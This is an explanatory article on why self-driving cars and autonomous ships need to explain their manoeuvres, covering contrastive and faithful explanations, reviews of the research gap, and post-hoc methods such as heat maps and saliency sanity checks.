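# Explainability of decisions in self-driving cars and autonomous ships, and why researchers call it a gap

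## What does it mean for a car or a ship to explain a decision?

Explainability is a system's ability to give people the reasons for a decision in a form they can understand. A self-driving car's decisions are to brake, steer, accelerate or wait. An autonomous ship's decisions are mostly changes of course and speed that keep it clear of other vessels and the shore. Software now makes many of these decisions, and the people who depend on it, such as passengers, bridge officers and accident investigators, can see the manoeuvre but not what led to it. Ship researchers take many of their concepts from research on cars, so the two fields share most of their vocabulary, though the traffic, speeds and rules differ.

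The decisions to be explained include everyday manoeuvres, such as a car stopping before a pedestrian crossing or a ship turning to starboard (right) when another vessel is coming towards it.

### From sensors to steering

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a self-driving car into perception, localisation, planning and control. Many engineers also treat prediction as a separate stage, which comes between perception and planning.

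Suppose the car is thirty metres from the crossing and a woman is walking towards the kerb. Perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and classifies an object ahead as a pedestrian. Localisation software, helped by satellite positioning, places the car on its map. Prediction software estimates where the woman will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, compares driving on, slowing and stopping, and selects stopping. The control system turns that choice into brake pressure.

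A passenger feels the same braking whichever stage caused it. The car may have stopped because the woman really was about to cross, because perception classified a litter bin as a child, because prediction overestimated the chance that someone would step into the road, or because the map shows a crossing that the city removed last year. The true explanation differs in each case, but most passengers would accept "it stopped for a pedestrian" in all of them.

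At sea the stages are much the same. Radar, cameras and the position reports that ships broadcast by radio supply the data. From the courses and speeds of both ships the software calculates how close they will come (the distance at the closest point of approach, or CPA) and how long that will take (TCPA). Then the planner looks for a way out. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, describe one widely used planner in detail. It generates a set of candidate trajectories, each a fixed change to the course and speed that the autopilot would otherwise follow, and simulates all of them. Each candidate then receives seven costs, for such things as collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departure from the planned course. For a traffic situation S and a candidate τ, the total is a plain sum of the separate costs f:

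φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

The planner selects the candidate with the lowest total. The ship follows it for five seconds, and the calculation starts again.

An end-to-end model merges these stages into one neural network, which takes in sensor data and puts out a path or a control command. The network computes this output using a great many numerical weights, and it need not contain a "pedestrian" label or a separate score for collision risk that an engineer could look up afterwards. Designers can train the network to produce labels too, but someone must still establish that whatever produced the label also produced the decision to brake.

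### Who is in charge, and under which rules

How much a person needs to know depends partly on what they still have to do. Most of the car industry uses a six-level scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

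The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has used four degrees of autonomy to describe maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). A first-degree ship has automated functions and decision support, with seafarers on board and ready to take control. People elsewhere control second- and third-degree ships, but only second-degree ships have seafarers aboard. A fourth-degree ship's own system makes the decisions. The scale combines where the people are with how much the software decides, and a ship may change degree during a voyage. Jose and colleagues expect human supervision of automated collision avoidance to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. In the arrangement they study, the system proposes a manoeuvre and a supervisor approves it or takes over.

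The traffic rules at sea are the COLREGs, the international regulations of 1972 for preventing collisions. The rules most relevant here apply to power-driven vessels in sight of one another. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it overtakes. The give-way ship must act early and make a change large enough for the other to notice. The stand-on ship, which has priority, holds its course and speed. It may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and it must act when the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. An officer watching a stand-on ship hold its course therefore cannot tell, without more information, whether it is obeying the rules or has failed to detect the danger.

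### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, distinguished transparency from explainability in a 2023 article, and Jose and colleagues build on that distinction. Transparency means showing what the system perceives and what it is currently doing, while explainability means making clear the objectives and decision-making behind those actions. A screen that outlines the pedestrian and marks where the car will stop is transparent, as is a chart display that shows the other ship's predicted track and the new route. Neither display gives the reason for the decision, although a viewer may well guess it.

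Display transparency and explainability are both meant to support situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition of situation awareness from Endsley's earlier work, which has three levels: perceiving what is around one, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The report describes display transparency as working in the moment and explainability as looking back at the logic of an action. In the committee's judgment, people in fast situations will decide mainly by what the display shows them, and explanations will mainly improve their mental model, which they use to predict what the system will do next time. The committee was concerned largely with military operations, and its view allows for exceptions. For instance, a ship's planner can calculate a turn some time before the ship has to begin it, which leaves time to explain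 the turn in advance.

A model is interpretable if a person, usually an engineer, can follow its inner workings directly, as with a short list of rules but not a large neural network. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, do not expect laypeople to understand an interpretable model quickly, and recommend adding explanations in ordinary language. Terminology varies across the literature. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, while the National Academies committee counts explainability as one component of a broader "system transparency".

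### What people ask

Most requests for an explanation take one of a few forms. The answers below are invented, but a system could give answers like them.

| Question | The car at the crossing | The ship meeting another head-on |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | Braking to a stop before the crossing; pedestrian detected at the left kerb | Turning 30 degrees to starboard; vessel detected ahead |
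| Why? | The pedestrian was about to step into the road | On the old course the ships would have passed only 100 metres apart |
| Why not something else? | At a slower roll the car would still have reached the crossing while she was on it | A turn to port would have broken the head-on rule |
| What next? | It will move off when she has reached the other side | It will return to its route once the other ship is past and clear |

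On Endsley's distinction the "what" and "what next" rows are matters of transparency, and the two "why" rows are matters of explainability.

A person can also ask what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, such as "If the ships had been due to pass a mile apart, this ship would have held its course." Researchers often confuse this with a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes the two. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change in the input that would alter the outcome, while a contrastive explanation describes what distinguishes two outcomes. The difference is less clear when there are only two options, such as braking or not braking, than when a ship's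 planner can choose from dozens of combinations of course and speed.

### Why "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?"

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But every event has too many causes. In *Making a Difference*, he points out that a fire needs both a spark and oxygen, yet normally only the spark explains it. Lipton chooses among causes by looking at what the question compares. People who ask why something happened commonly have an alternative in mind, which he calls the foil, and they want a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one and another country with the same drought did not.

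Lipton also explains why people use foils. Asking only why a ship turned means asking what would have been different beforehand if she had not turned, and a ship can fail to turn in endless ways. Naming one alternative narrows the question and holds fixed everything the two cases share. In his example, a complete list of the causes of a car's black exhaust smoke would include many that also keep the engine running, and an owner who removed one of those might end up with a car that does not start. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is far more useful for a repair.

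The explanation for a ship's decision changes with the foil, the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the ship's planner adds up penalties for each option and picks the lowest total. In this invented example, holding course scores 80 for collision risk and 20 for breaking the head-on rule, 100 in all. A turn to starboard scores 5 for risk and 15 for leaving the route, 20 in all. A turn to port scores 8 for risk, 40 for breaking the rule and 15 for leaving the route, 63 in all. The planner picks starboard over holding course mainly because the penalty for collision risk is 75 lower. It picks starboard over port almost entirely because of the rule, since the risk hardly differs. An officer who asked why the ship didn't turn to port would learn nothing from the answer "to avoid a collision", since a turn to port would have avoided it too.

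Lipton concedes that his account is easiest to apply when the event and the foil are both actual cases, such as two countries or two years, and harder when the foil never happened. In driving and navigation, the foil is nearly always an alternative that nobody tried with that vehicle at that moment. A planner that scores its options partly avoids this problem, because it has simulated the rejected manoeuvre and can compare its score with that of the chosen one, but an end-to-end model may not have scored any alternative.

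Lipton's argument reached computer science largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It concludes that explanations are contrastive, and that they are selective, in that people pick one or two causes and do not expect the whole chain. It also concludes that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and that explanations are social, part of an exchange in which the explainer allows for what the other person already believes. Surprise links several of these findings, because people tend to ask about what they did not expect, with what they did expect as the foil.

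Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and a good answer to those traces an unbroken causal chain. A passenger on a first ride may be asking this kind of question. The practical difficulty is greater than the philosophical one, because people rarely state their foil. A passenger who asks "why did we stop?" may mean "rather than drive on", "here rather than closer to the crossing" or "so abruptly". If the software guesses wrong, its answer will be correct but won't address what the passenger asked. Reading the question as "why did we stop rather than not stop?" does not help, because answering that means listing every cause, as Miller notes, citing Lipton.

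### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation can answer the right question and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies to any model. Its example of how the two can differ is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. In a car, such a generator would learn that people say "because a pedestrian was crossing" when cars stop at crossings, and would produce that sentence whether or not the pedestrian affected the car's decision.

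Justification is also easily confused with explanation. Miller defines it as an account of why a decision was good, which need not describe how the system reached the decision. If a car stops for a crossing with a person on it, the rule that drivers must give way to people on a crossing justifies the stop, even if the car braked because it detected a litter bin.

The text generator gives post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the system has decided. The alternative is to build the explanation in, by using a model that a person can follow as it stands. Either kind of explanation can be faithful to how the system decided, but neither is guaranteed to be. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers had made that claim for attention weights, the numbers that govern how heavily a network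 draws on each part of its input, and later work cast doubt on it. Jose and colleagues call their own method post-hoc, yet it takes its reasons from the costs that the planner actually compared. However, their simulations assume perfect knowledge of where the other vessels are. With a false radar echo, the same method would faithfully report the planner's reasons for avoiding a ship that does not exist.

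Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot show whether it reflects the model's reasoning, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Better performance by users cannot show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that displays sensible-looking highlights when its output is correct and nonsense when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they would learn when to distrust the output, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning. A more direct test, called erasure, is to remove a pedestrian from the recorded sensor data, run the software again, and see whether the car still brakes. This test can also mislead. If two pedestrians are at the kerb and either would have been enough to make the car stop, removing just one changes nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that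 neither caused the stop.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will go wrong for some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. Someone might then rely on an explanation at a crossing in daylight but not in heavy rain at night. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary from model to model.

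### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations from cars into three groups: end-users and the wider public, technical staff, and regulators, with whom they group insurers. Ships also need to explain decisions to the officer on the bridge and the operator in a remote operations centre, an onshore site from which people supervise or steer ships. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

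| Who asks | What they mainly need | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Plain words: what the car has detected, why it acted, what comes next | Seconds, or the rest of the ride |
| Safety driver | Whether the system has missed something and a takeover is necessary | A second or a few |
| Ship's officer | The other vessels, CPA and TCPA, the proposed manoeuvre and the rule behind it | Often minutes; less in narrow waters |
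| Remote operator | The same, plus what a person aboard would see, hear or feel | Often minutes, perhaps divided among several ships |
| Developer | Which component produced the decision, in technical detail | Hours to weeks |
| Investigator | A record, open to checking, of what the system detected, decided and did | Months |
| People nearby | Whether the vehicle has detected them and will give way | A second or two for a pedestrian; minutes for another ship |

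Safety drivers, developers, passengers and investigators need different explanations. A safety driver only has time for a few words, such as "stopping for pedestrian", which is too little for a developer to work with. Their purposes can also conflict. Miller remarks that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation might in some cases matter more than the true cause. A company that wants calm passengers has that aim, but an investigator needs the true cause. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators would have few clues to the cause, among them what the vehicle detected and which road rules and signs it acted on, and an explanation written to calm passengers could mislead the investigation.

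## Why do researchers say explainability has been neglected?

Researchers often describe a "gap" in work on explainable driving, and they use the word for at least five complaints. They publish fewer papers on explainability than on perception and control. Existing methods more often explain what the cameras detected than why the planner chose a manoeuvre. Researchers seldom test explanations on people, and rarely do so outside a simulator. Research on ships also lags behind research on cars. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

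Most of that evidence comes from literature reviews. Omeiza and colleagues list twenty works in their main table, which they describe as a representative subset. Atakishiyev and colleagues list 38 studies in theirs, which runs to 2022 in its updated version. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) criticises both reviews because nobody else could repeat their searches. Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 for papers whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned explanation or interpretation together with autonomous driving and either safety or trust. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on general frameworks, and after reading these they kept 84. Each had to propose something concrete, such as a system or an algorithm, and give safety or trust as a motive.

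Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, searched Google Scholar for papers from 2018 to 2023. They found 169 and kept 135. They chose a looser method than a systematic review, partly to include preprints and technical reports. All of these searches stop by the end of 2023, so the counts below exclude newer papers.

### Are there fewer papers?

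Omeiza and colleagues complain that a large body of research explains single neurons or single networks, while only "a handful" of papers explain a whole system such as a car. This compares one part of explainability research with another. Testing whether explainability gets less attention than perception or control would require matched searches over the same databases and years. Neither Omeiza and colleagues nor Kuznietsov and colleagues do this, so their evidence doesn't establish the first complaint, that explainability gets less attention than those fields.

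The search figures that Kuznietsov and colleagues report can't be used for such a comparison. Their broader searches returned thousands of papers before they narrowed them to particular parts of the driving system. But the search terms included the word stems "expla" and "interp", which match any abstract that uses a word like "explain" or "interpret", whether or not the paper is about explainability. Even a well-matched count would be hard to interpret. A car cannot drive without perception, so one would expect a huge perception literature even if explainability had all the researchers it needed.

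A growing number of studies address explainability, even though researchers call it neglected. Of the 38 studies that Atakishiyev and colleagues list, three date from 2016 to 2018 and fifteen from 2021 alone. They chose the studies themselves, so these counts are only a rough guide, but Kuznietsov and colleagues also report that the number of publications is rising each year.

### What the cameras saw and why the planner chose

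The second complaint has better support. In the table by Omeiza and colleagues, 17 of the 20 works concern perception and three concern planning. Two of those three are mainly about robots in general, which leaves one planning paper about cars. Atakishiyev and colleagues also note the emphasis on perception, and suggest it exists because explanations of perception help people understand how accurately the car senses its surroundings.

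The later review seems to contradict this. Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the methods they found into five ways of using explanation to make driving safer or more trustworthy. The following counts are based on the entries in their tables.

| Use of explanation | How it works | Perception | Planning and prediction | Control | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving software is itself simple enough to follow | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
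| Surrogate model | A simple model imitates an opaque one, and people read the imitation | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | A readable model checks the opaque model's output | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanation | The system puts out extra information, such as a heat map, with its decision | 10 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Safety validation | A readable algorithm invents dangerous behaviour by other road users, for testing the car | five papers, not divided by stage | | | |

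The entries add up to 85, one more than the review's reported total of 84 papers. Planning and prediction account for the most, with 36, compared with 22 for perception.

However, "planning and prediction" covers two different jobs. Judging by the task listed for each method, only about 15 of the 36 deal with the car's own choice of action, path or route. Most of the others predict what other road users will do or estimate the risk of an accident. Explaining why the software expects the car in the next lane to pull out is useful, but it doesn't tell a passenger why their own car braked.

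Many of the planning methods also lack a way to present explanations to people. Of the 22 methods with an interpretable design, only five list a medium for the explanation, such as text or a picture. The others mostly provide only the model itself, for example a decision tree.

End-to-end models, by contrast, get plenty of attention, but 18 of the 20 methods produce auxiliary explanations, most of which rank parts of the input by importance. Suppose a heat map highlights a woman at a crossing. The network may have braked because it predicted that she would step out, or it may have predicted that she would wait and braked for the car in front. The heat map would look much the same in either case, because it shows which parts of the image influenced the network but not what the network predicted from them.

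Papers on planning exist, but few of them give a reason for the car's own manoeuvre that a non-engineer could use. Contrastive explanations are even rarer. Only two of the twenty works in the table by Omeiza and colleagues offer them, and Omeiza is the lead author of both.

The reviews disagree about how neglected control is. Kuznietsov and colleagues call it consistently more neglected than perception and planning, and found two papers on it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues say that research has concentrated on control and perception. They classify 89 papers under control, 24 under perception, 16 under planning and two under localisation, with a few more spanning several stages. The reviews disagree mainly because they define control differently. For Kuznietsov and colleagues, it is the last step, where software turns a planned path into steering and brake pressure. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues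 also include explanations of driving actions, such as stopping or changing lane, which many engineers would call planning decisions. They do find little research on planning, and they class all 16 planning papers as technical work aimed at experts rather than at drivers or passengers.

Most leading perception systems use lidar, but Kuznietsov and colleagues found far less work on explaining how software interprets lidar data than on how it interprets camera images. They also found little on explaining software that combines data from several sensors.

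### Tests on people, and tests outside the simulator

Omeiza and colleagues use a category from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, "unvalidated guidelines", for explanation methods based on the designers' own experience without further justification. For example, a designer might decide that a list of influence scores is a good explanation and publish the method without checking whether anyone understands the scores. The alternatives are to ask users first what they need, or to start from a psychological theory of explanation. Omeiza and colleagues place twelve of the twenty works they classify under unvalidated guidelines alone. Seven drew on studies of users, two of them together with psychological theory, and one combined a user study with unvalidated guidelines.

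Other reviews give similar proportions. Of the 38 studies in the table by Atakishiyev and colleagues, five involved users and 24 were aimed only at developers. In the tables by Kuznietsov and colleagues, seven of 80 methods came with a user study. (The true figure may be slightly higher, since the reviewers mention human ratings of one further method, which they don't count as a user study.) Three of the seven had an interpretable design, and the reviewers thought only one of those three was thoroughly studied for what its explanations do for users. They point out that many of these papers claim in their introductions to improve trust or understanding but never test whether they do.

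But whether researchers appear to ignore people depends on which search terms a review uses. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues searched for "transparency", "feedback" and "communication" as well as "explainable", and so found research by human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines. Of the 135 papers in their review, 67 specify an intended audience: drivers in 32, passengers in 8, both drivers and passengers in 7, pedestrians in 16 and other vehicles in 4.

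The two sets of figures are compatible because the experiments tested people on simplified tasks. According to Omeiza and colleagues, the studies of explanations and trust used either artificial laboratory tasks, with little or no connection to a real driving system, or "microworlds", which keep only a system's critical elements. Such experiments can show which messages people like and understand, but not whether a car's software could generate those messages or whether they would be true. Engineers, meanwhile, build software that does generate explanations, but mostly don't show them to anyone. Few studies both generate explanations with software and test them on people. One of the few that come close is the study of CEMA, a method whose developers asked more than 200 people online to judge its explanations against ones that humans had written.

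Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that researchers typically assess explanations for users in virtual or simulated environments. This criticism does not apply as stated to tests of the explanation methods themselves, because many use recordings of real driving. The BDD-X dataset, for example, has about 7,000 clips of about 40 seconds each. However, a recording cannot react to the software's decisions. If the software would have braked a second earlier than the recorded driver, the footage does not change, so researchers cannot learn how the scene or a passenger would have responded.

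It is unclear how much any of this distorts the results. People in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them, which could greatly affect measurements of trust but have little effect on tests of whether a sentence is clear. Omeiza and colleagues argue for studies on real roads mainly because they would like researchers to track how trust changes as people gain experience with the car.

### Do ships lag behind cars?

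The figures for ships come from a systematic review of decision transparency in collision avoidance. Decision transparency means whether navigators can see and understand what the software has decided. The reviewers searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles in English published between January 2012 and September 2023. They kept 22 of 111 candidates (17 journal articles and five conference papers).

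The fraction of papers a review keeps is weak evidence of neglect, because a broad search brings in more irrelevant papers than a narrow one, and Kuznietsov and colleagues also discarded most of what they found. The totals are better evidence. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues kept 135 papers on cars from six years, while the maritime reviewers kept 22 from almost twelve. The two teams used different databases, search terms and criteria, so the ratio is imprecise, but a difference that large makes it likely that the literature on ships is much smaller.

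It also has a different mix of topics. Thirteen of the 22 papers deal with strategies, such as fitting the software to the way navigators think or analysing its risks. Eight deal with visualisation, such as colouring the sectors around a ship by how safe it would be to steer into them. Only four deal with technology (some papers count in more than one group). Not all of the papers are about autonomous ships. One evaluated a display for vessel traffic service operators, who monitor shipping from the shore.

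There are many methods for generating explanations of self-driving cars' decisions, but few have been tested on users. A larger share of the research on ships starts from the operator, but software that can produce the reasons for a ship's decisions seems scarce. The maritime reviewers complain that the papers stress situation awareness without saying how they define it, and that there are few real-world cases to learn from. They also pass on a suggestion to look to aviation, so ship researchers could borrow from that field as well as from research on cars.

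### Why it might have happened

Perception researchers have something that explanation researchers mostly lack, which is a right answer to compare their results with. People can draw the outline of every car and pedestrian in a photograph, and a program can then score a model against those outlines. A common measure is intersection over union. If A is the area that the model marked as a pedestrian and B is the area that a person marked, the score is

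IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Results on a shared set of images are then easy to compare. Atakishiyev and colleagues mention a model that averaged 59.8 per cent across the classes of object in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, and beat two well-known competitors.

Nobody can label the true reason for a network's decision as they can label an object in an image. For the BDD-X dataset, people wrote down why the vehicle in each clip acted as it did. A program can measure how closely a generated explanation resembles those sentences, but a close match shows only that the explanation is plausible. Omeiza and colleagues object that such annotations are human rationalisations, and that a model trained on them is very hard to check for faithfulness. Kuznietsov and colleagues say it is also difficult to evaluate whether a heat map is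 correct. It is reasonable to infer that this difficulty steered researchers towards perception, since a field where progress is easy to measure is attractive to work in, but the reviews state only the difficulty itself.

A second possible cause is that engineers didn't use to need explanations, because they could read a hand-written controller line by line and, in a modular system, trace an error to the stage where it began. Kuznietsov and colleagues say that early AI, which used explicit symbols and rules, was interpretable to varying degrees, but they don't offer this as a reason for the shortage of work on explaining control. The shortage puzzles them because there is now so much research on controllers that use neural networks. That research also makes readable code a weaker reason than it may once have been.

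The industry's move towards end-to-end models is also relevant. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a trade-off that carmakers face. Errors in a modular system are easy to locate, but they pass from one stage to the next and accumulate. An end-to-end model avoids this accumulation because training tunes the whole network for the final task, but the model is less explainable. The paper attributes the industry's large investment in end-to-end driving to its advantages in safety and efficiency. One could infer that companies accepted less explainability to gain those advantages.

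Outside researchers also lack data on how self-driving cars make decisions. Omeiza and colleagues examined seven driving datasets that researchers could use to develop explanations. All seven record the world outside the vehicle. Only one also records signals from inside it, and that one is a study of human drivers, so it contains no planner's decisions. An outside researcher can use this material to explain what was in front of the car, but not which options a planner rejected. This may account for much of the tilt towards perception, whether or not companies were being secretive. Commercial secrecy is a popular explanation for the gap, and it would be natural for a company to keep its planner to itself, but the reviews document only that data is missing, not why. Omeiza and colleagues also describe an Oxford project that tried to do better, Sense-Assess-eXplain, which recorded wheel angle,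 acceleration and braking from a Jaguar Land Rover along with the spoken thoughts of the driving instructor at the wheel.

The reviews are most explicit about the split between research communities. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a "disconnect" between research on what users need and research on explaining the driving software, and say that developers usually work on explanation methods in isolation. Omeiza and colleagues list a shortage of interdisciplinary work among the field's main challenges. This split is a more plausible explanation for the lack of user tests than the other causes are. A computer scientist can publish a new kind of heat map by running it on a standard dataset, and a psychologist can test messages on volunteers without any driving software, so neither needs a partner in the other field. Omeiza and colleagues also suggest that some types of explanation may be rare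 simply because the field is young.

### A gap that every survey fills

There is reason to be suspicious of claims that explainability has been neglected, because researchers need to show that their work is new, and they usually do so by saying that others have overlooked something. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues set out to "fill the gap" with a survey that covered every stage of driving and the needs of different users. Kuznietsov and colleagues then found the earlier surveys unsystematic, and offered a systematic one along with SafeX, a conceptual design that attaches a monitor and a source of explanations to each stage of the car's software. In 2024, Atakishiyev and colleagues aimed to "bridge the gaps" between explainability and safety. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues present a roadmap because they think it remains unclear how to adapt explanations to different users.

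The reviews are also less independent than they appear. Lars Kunze is an author of both the 2021 survey and the 2025 roadmap, and Atakishiyev is the lead author of two of the papers. Several driving studies appear in more than one review, so the reviews agree partly because they draw on the same research.

A new survey can make up for the lack of a good survey without filling the gaps it reports, because it doesn't study passengers in cars or get planner data released. Omeiza and colleagues described a shortage of user studies in 2021, and Kuznietsov and colleagues still found one when they searched two years later with a stricter method. That persistence is better evidence of a real shortage than any author's statement that one exists.

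### Does a good safety record make explanations unnecessary?

A deeper objection is that explainability may matter less than its researchers think. On this view, if self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, society should welcome them whether or not anyone can explain the cars' decisions. Patients take medicines whose workings doctors only partly understand, because trials have shown that the medicines help. By the same reasoning, a regulator with limited money should spend it on counting crashes.

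An explanation does not itself prevent a collision. Atakishiyev and colleagues believe that explanations can improve safety, but they concede in their 2024 paper that automotive researchers have not yet rigorously explored whether explanations do so. A bad explanation could even do harm. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a plausible but false explanation may lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

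One reply is that a convincing safety record takes a long time to build up, at least for fatal crashes. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. At the human rate, that happens after about 300 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so comparing those rates takes fewer miles. But a company that replaces its software along the way has to argue that the old miles still count for the new version.

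Rare situations make this harder. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe driving as heavy-tailed, meaning that unusual scenarios make up a large part of what a car must cope with. A fleet can have an excellent average record and still have a flaw that appears only in particular conditions, such as when low sun falls on a wet crossing. Engineers who know which features of a scene led to one failure can build further tests around them, as the safety-validation methods in the table above aim to do. Explanations used this way help to improve the fleet's record.

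I think the decisive argument for explainability is that a crash rate describes a whole fleet, while many of the people who ask for reasons want to know about one event.

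## How can a driving decision be explained after it has been made?

To explain one event, engineers can use a post-hoc method, which doesn't require them to redesign the planner around concepts that people can read, or train it to state its reasons in words. Some of these methods mark the parts of a camera image that influenced the output. Others look for a small change to the scene that would have altered the decision, or replay the situation many times in a simulator. (Some ship researchers use surrogate models instead, in the form of decision trees.)

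| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | An image and the network | The same image with influential regions coloured | Usually access to the network's weights |
| Counterfactual image | An image, the network and the opposite decision | An altered image that produces the opposite decision | The network's weights, and a second network that generates realistic street scenes |
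| Causal simulation | A log of recent movements and a question | A ranked list of reasons | The planner and a traffic simulator |

### Heat maps from gradients and attention

Many heat maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For an image x and an output S, such as the score for "pedestrian" or the steering angle, the heat map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

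with one value for each pixel. Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it can fail when the evidence is overwhelming. Suppose that a network's braking output reaches its maximum once 50 pixels of a pedestrian are visible, and that the pedestrian fills 400. Altering any one of those pixels makes no difference, so each gets a gradient of zero, although the pedestrian is the whole reason for braking. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by fading the image in from a blank one and adding up the gradients along the way.

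Attention weights, by contrast, are part of the network's own calculation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer using video of human driving. Its early layers turn each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell. The network then calculates a score s for every cell and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

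α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The network multiplies each cell's numbers by that cell's weight before it calculates the steering angle. The weights form a heat map when laid over the frame. Attention had little effect on accuracy. On three sets of test recordings, the network's average steering error was within about a tenth of a degree of that of a similar network without attention.

A large weight only means that a cell's content reaches the later layers, which may not use it. For instance, the network gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To find out which bright regions of the heat maps mattered, Kim and Canny grouped them into blobs and reran the network with one blob blacked out at a time. Most of the blobs had no real effect on the steering (62 per cent in one dataset and 58 per cent in another), and they removed these from the heat maps.

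Masking is a form of erasure, so it can also miss a cause when either of two objects would have led to the same decision. The network was not trained on images with black patches, so its output may change because of the patch rather than because the object is missing. Kim and Canny's experiment was also narrow. Most of the video showed daytime highway driving in clear weather, and they left out frames in which the car had stopped. Their network steered but didn't brake, and they did not test the heat maps on people.

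### Do heat maps depend on what the network has learned?

A heat map can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and drew a new heat map at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

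Plain gradients did change, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it calculates the gradient, produced much the same pictures from a randomised network as from a trained one. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This is a particular danger in driving, because viewers expect a heat map to highlight the outlines of cars, kerbs and pedestrians.

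It is debatable how much the randomisation test proves, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Street scenes contain many objects, so this version of the test may be more relevant to cars, though neither this paper nor the original one tested a driving model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both of the original tests to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to driving.

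Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new design of image classifier and found that the heat maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. Passing the test shows only that a heat map depends on the network's weights, and the map could still mark the wrong cause.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image can show whether a traffic light's colour affected a driving decision, because it changes the content of the scene. If turning the light green changes the decision, the colour mattered. A heat map can highlight the light but doesn't show whether the decision depended on its colour.

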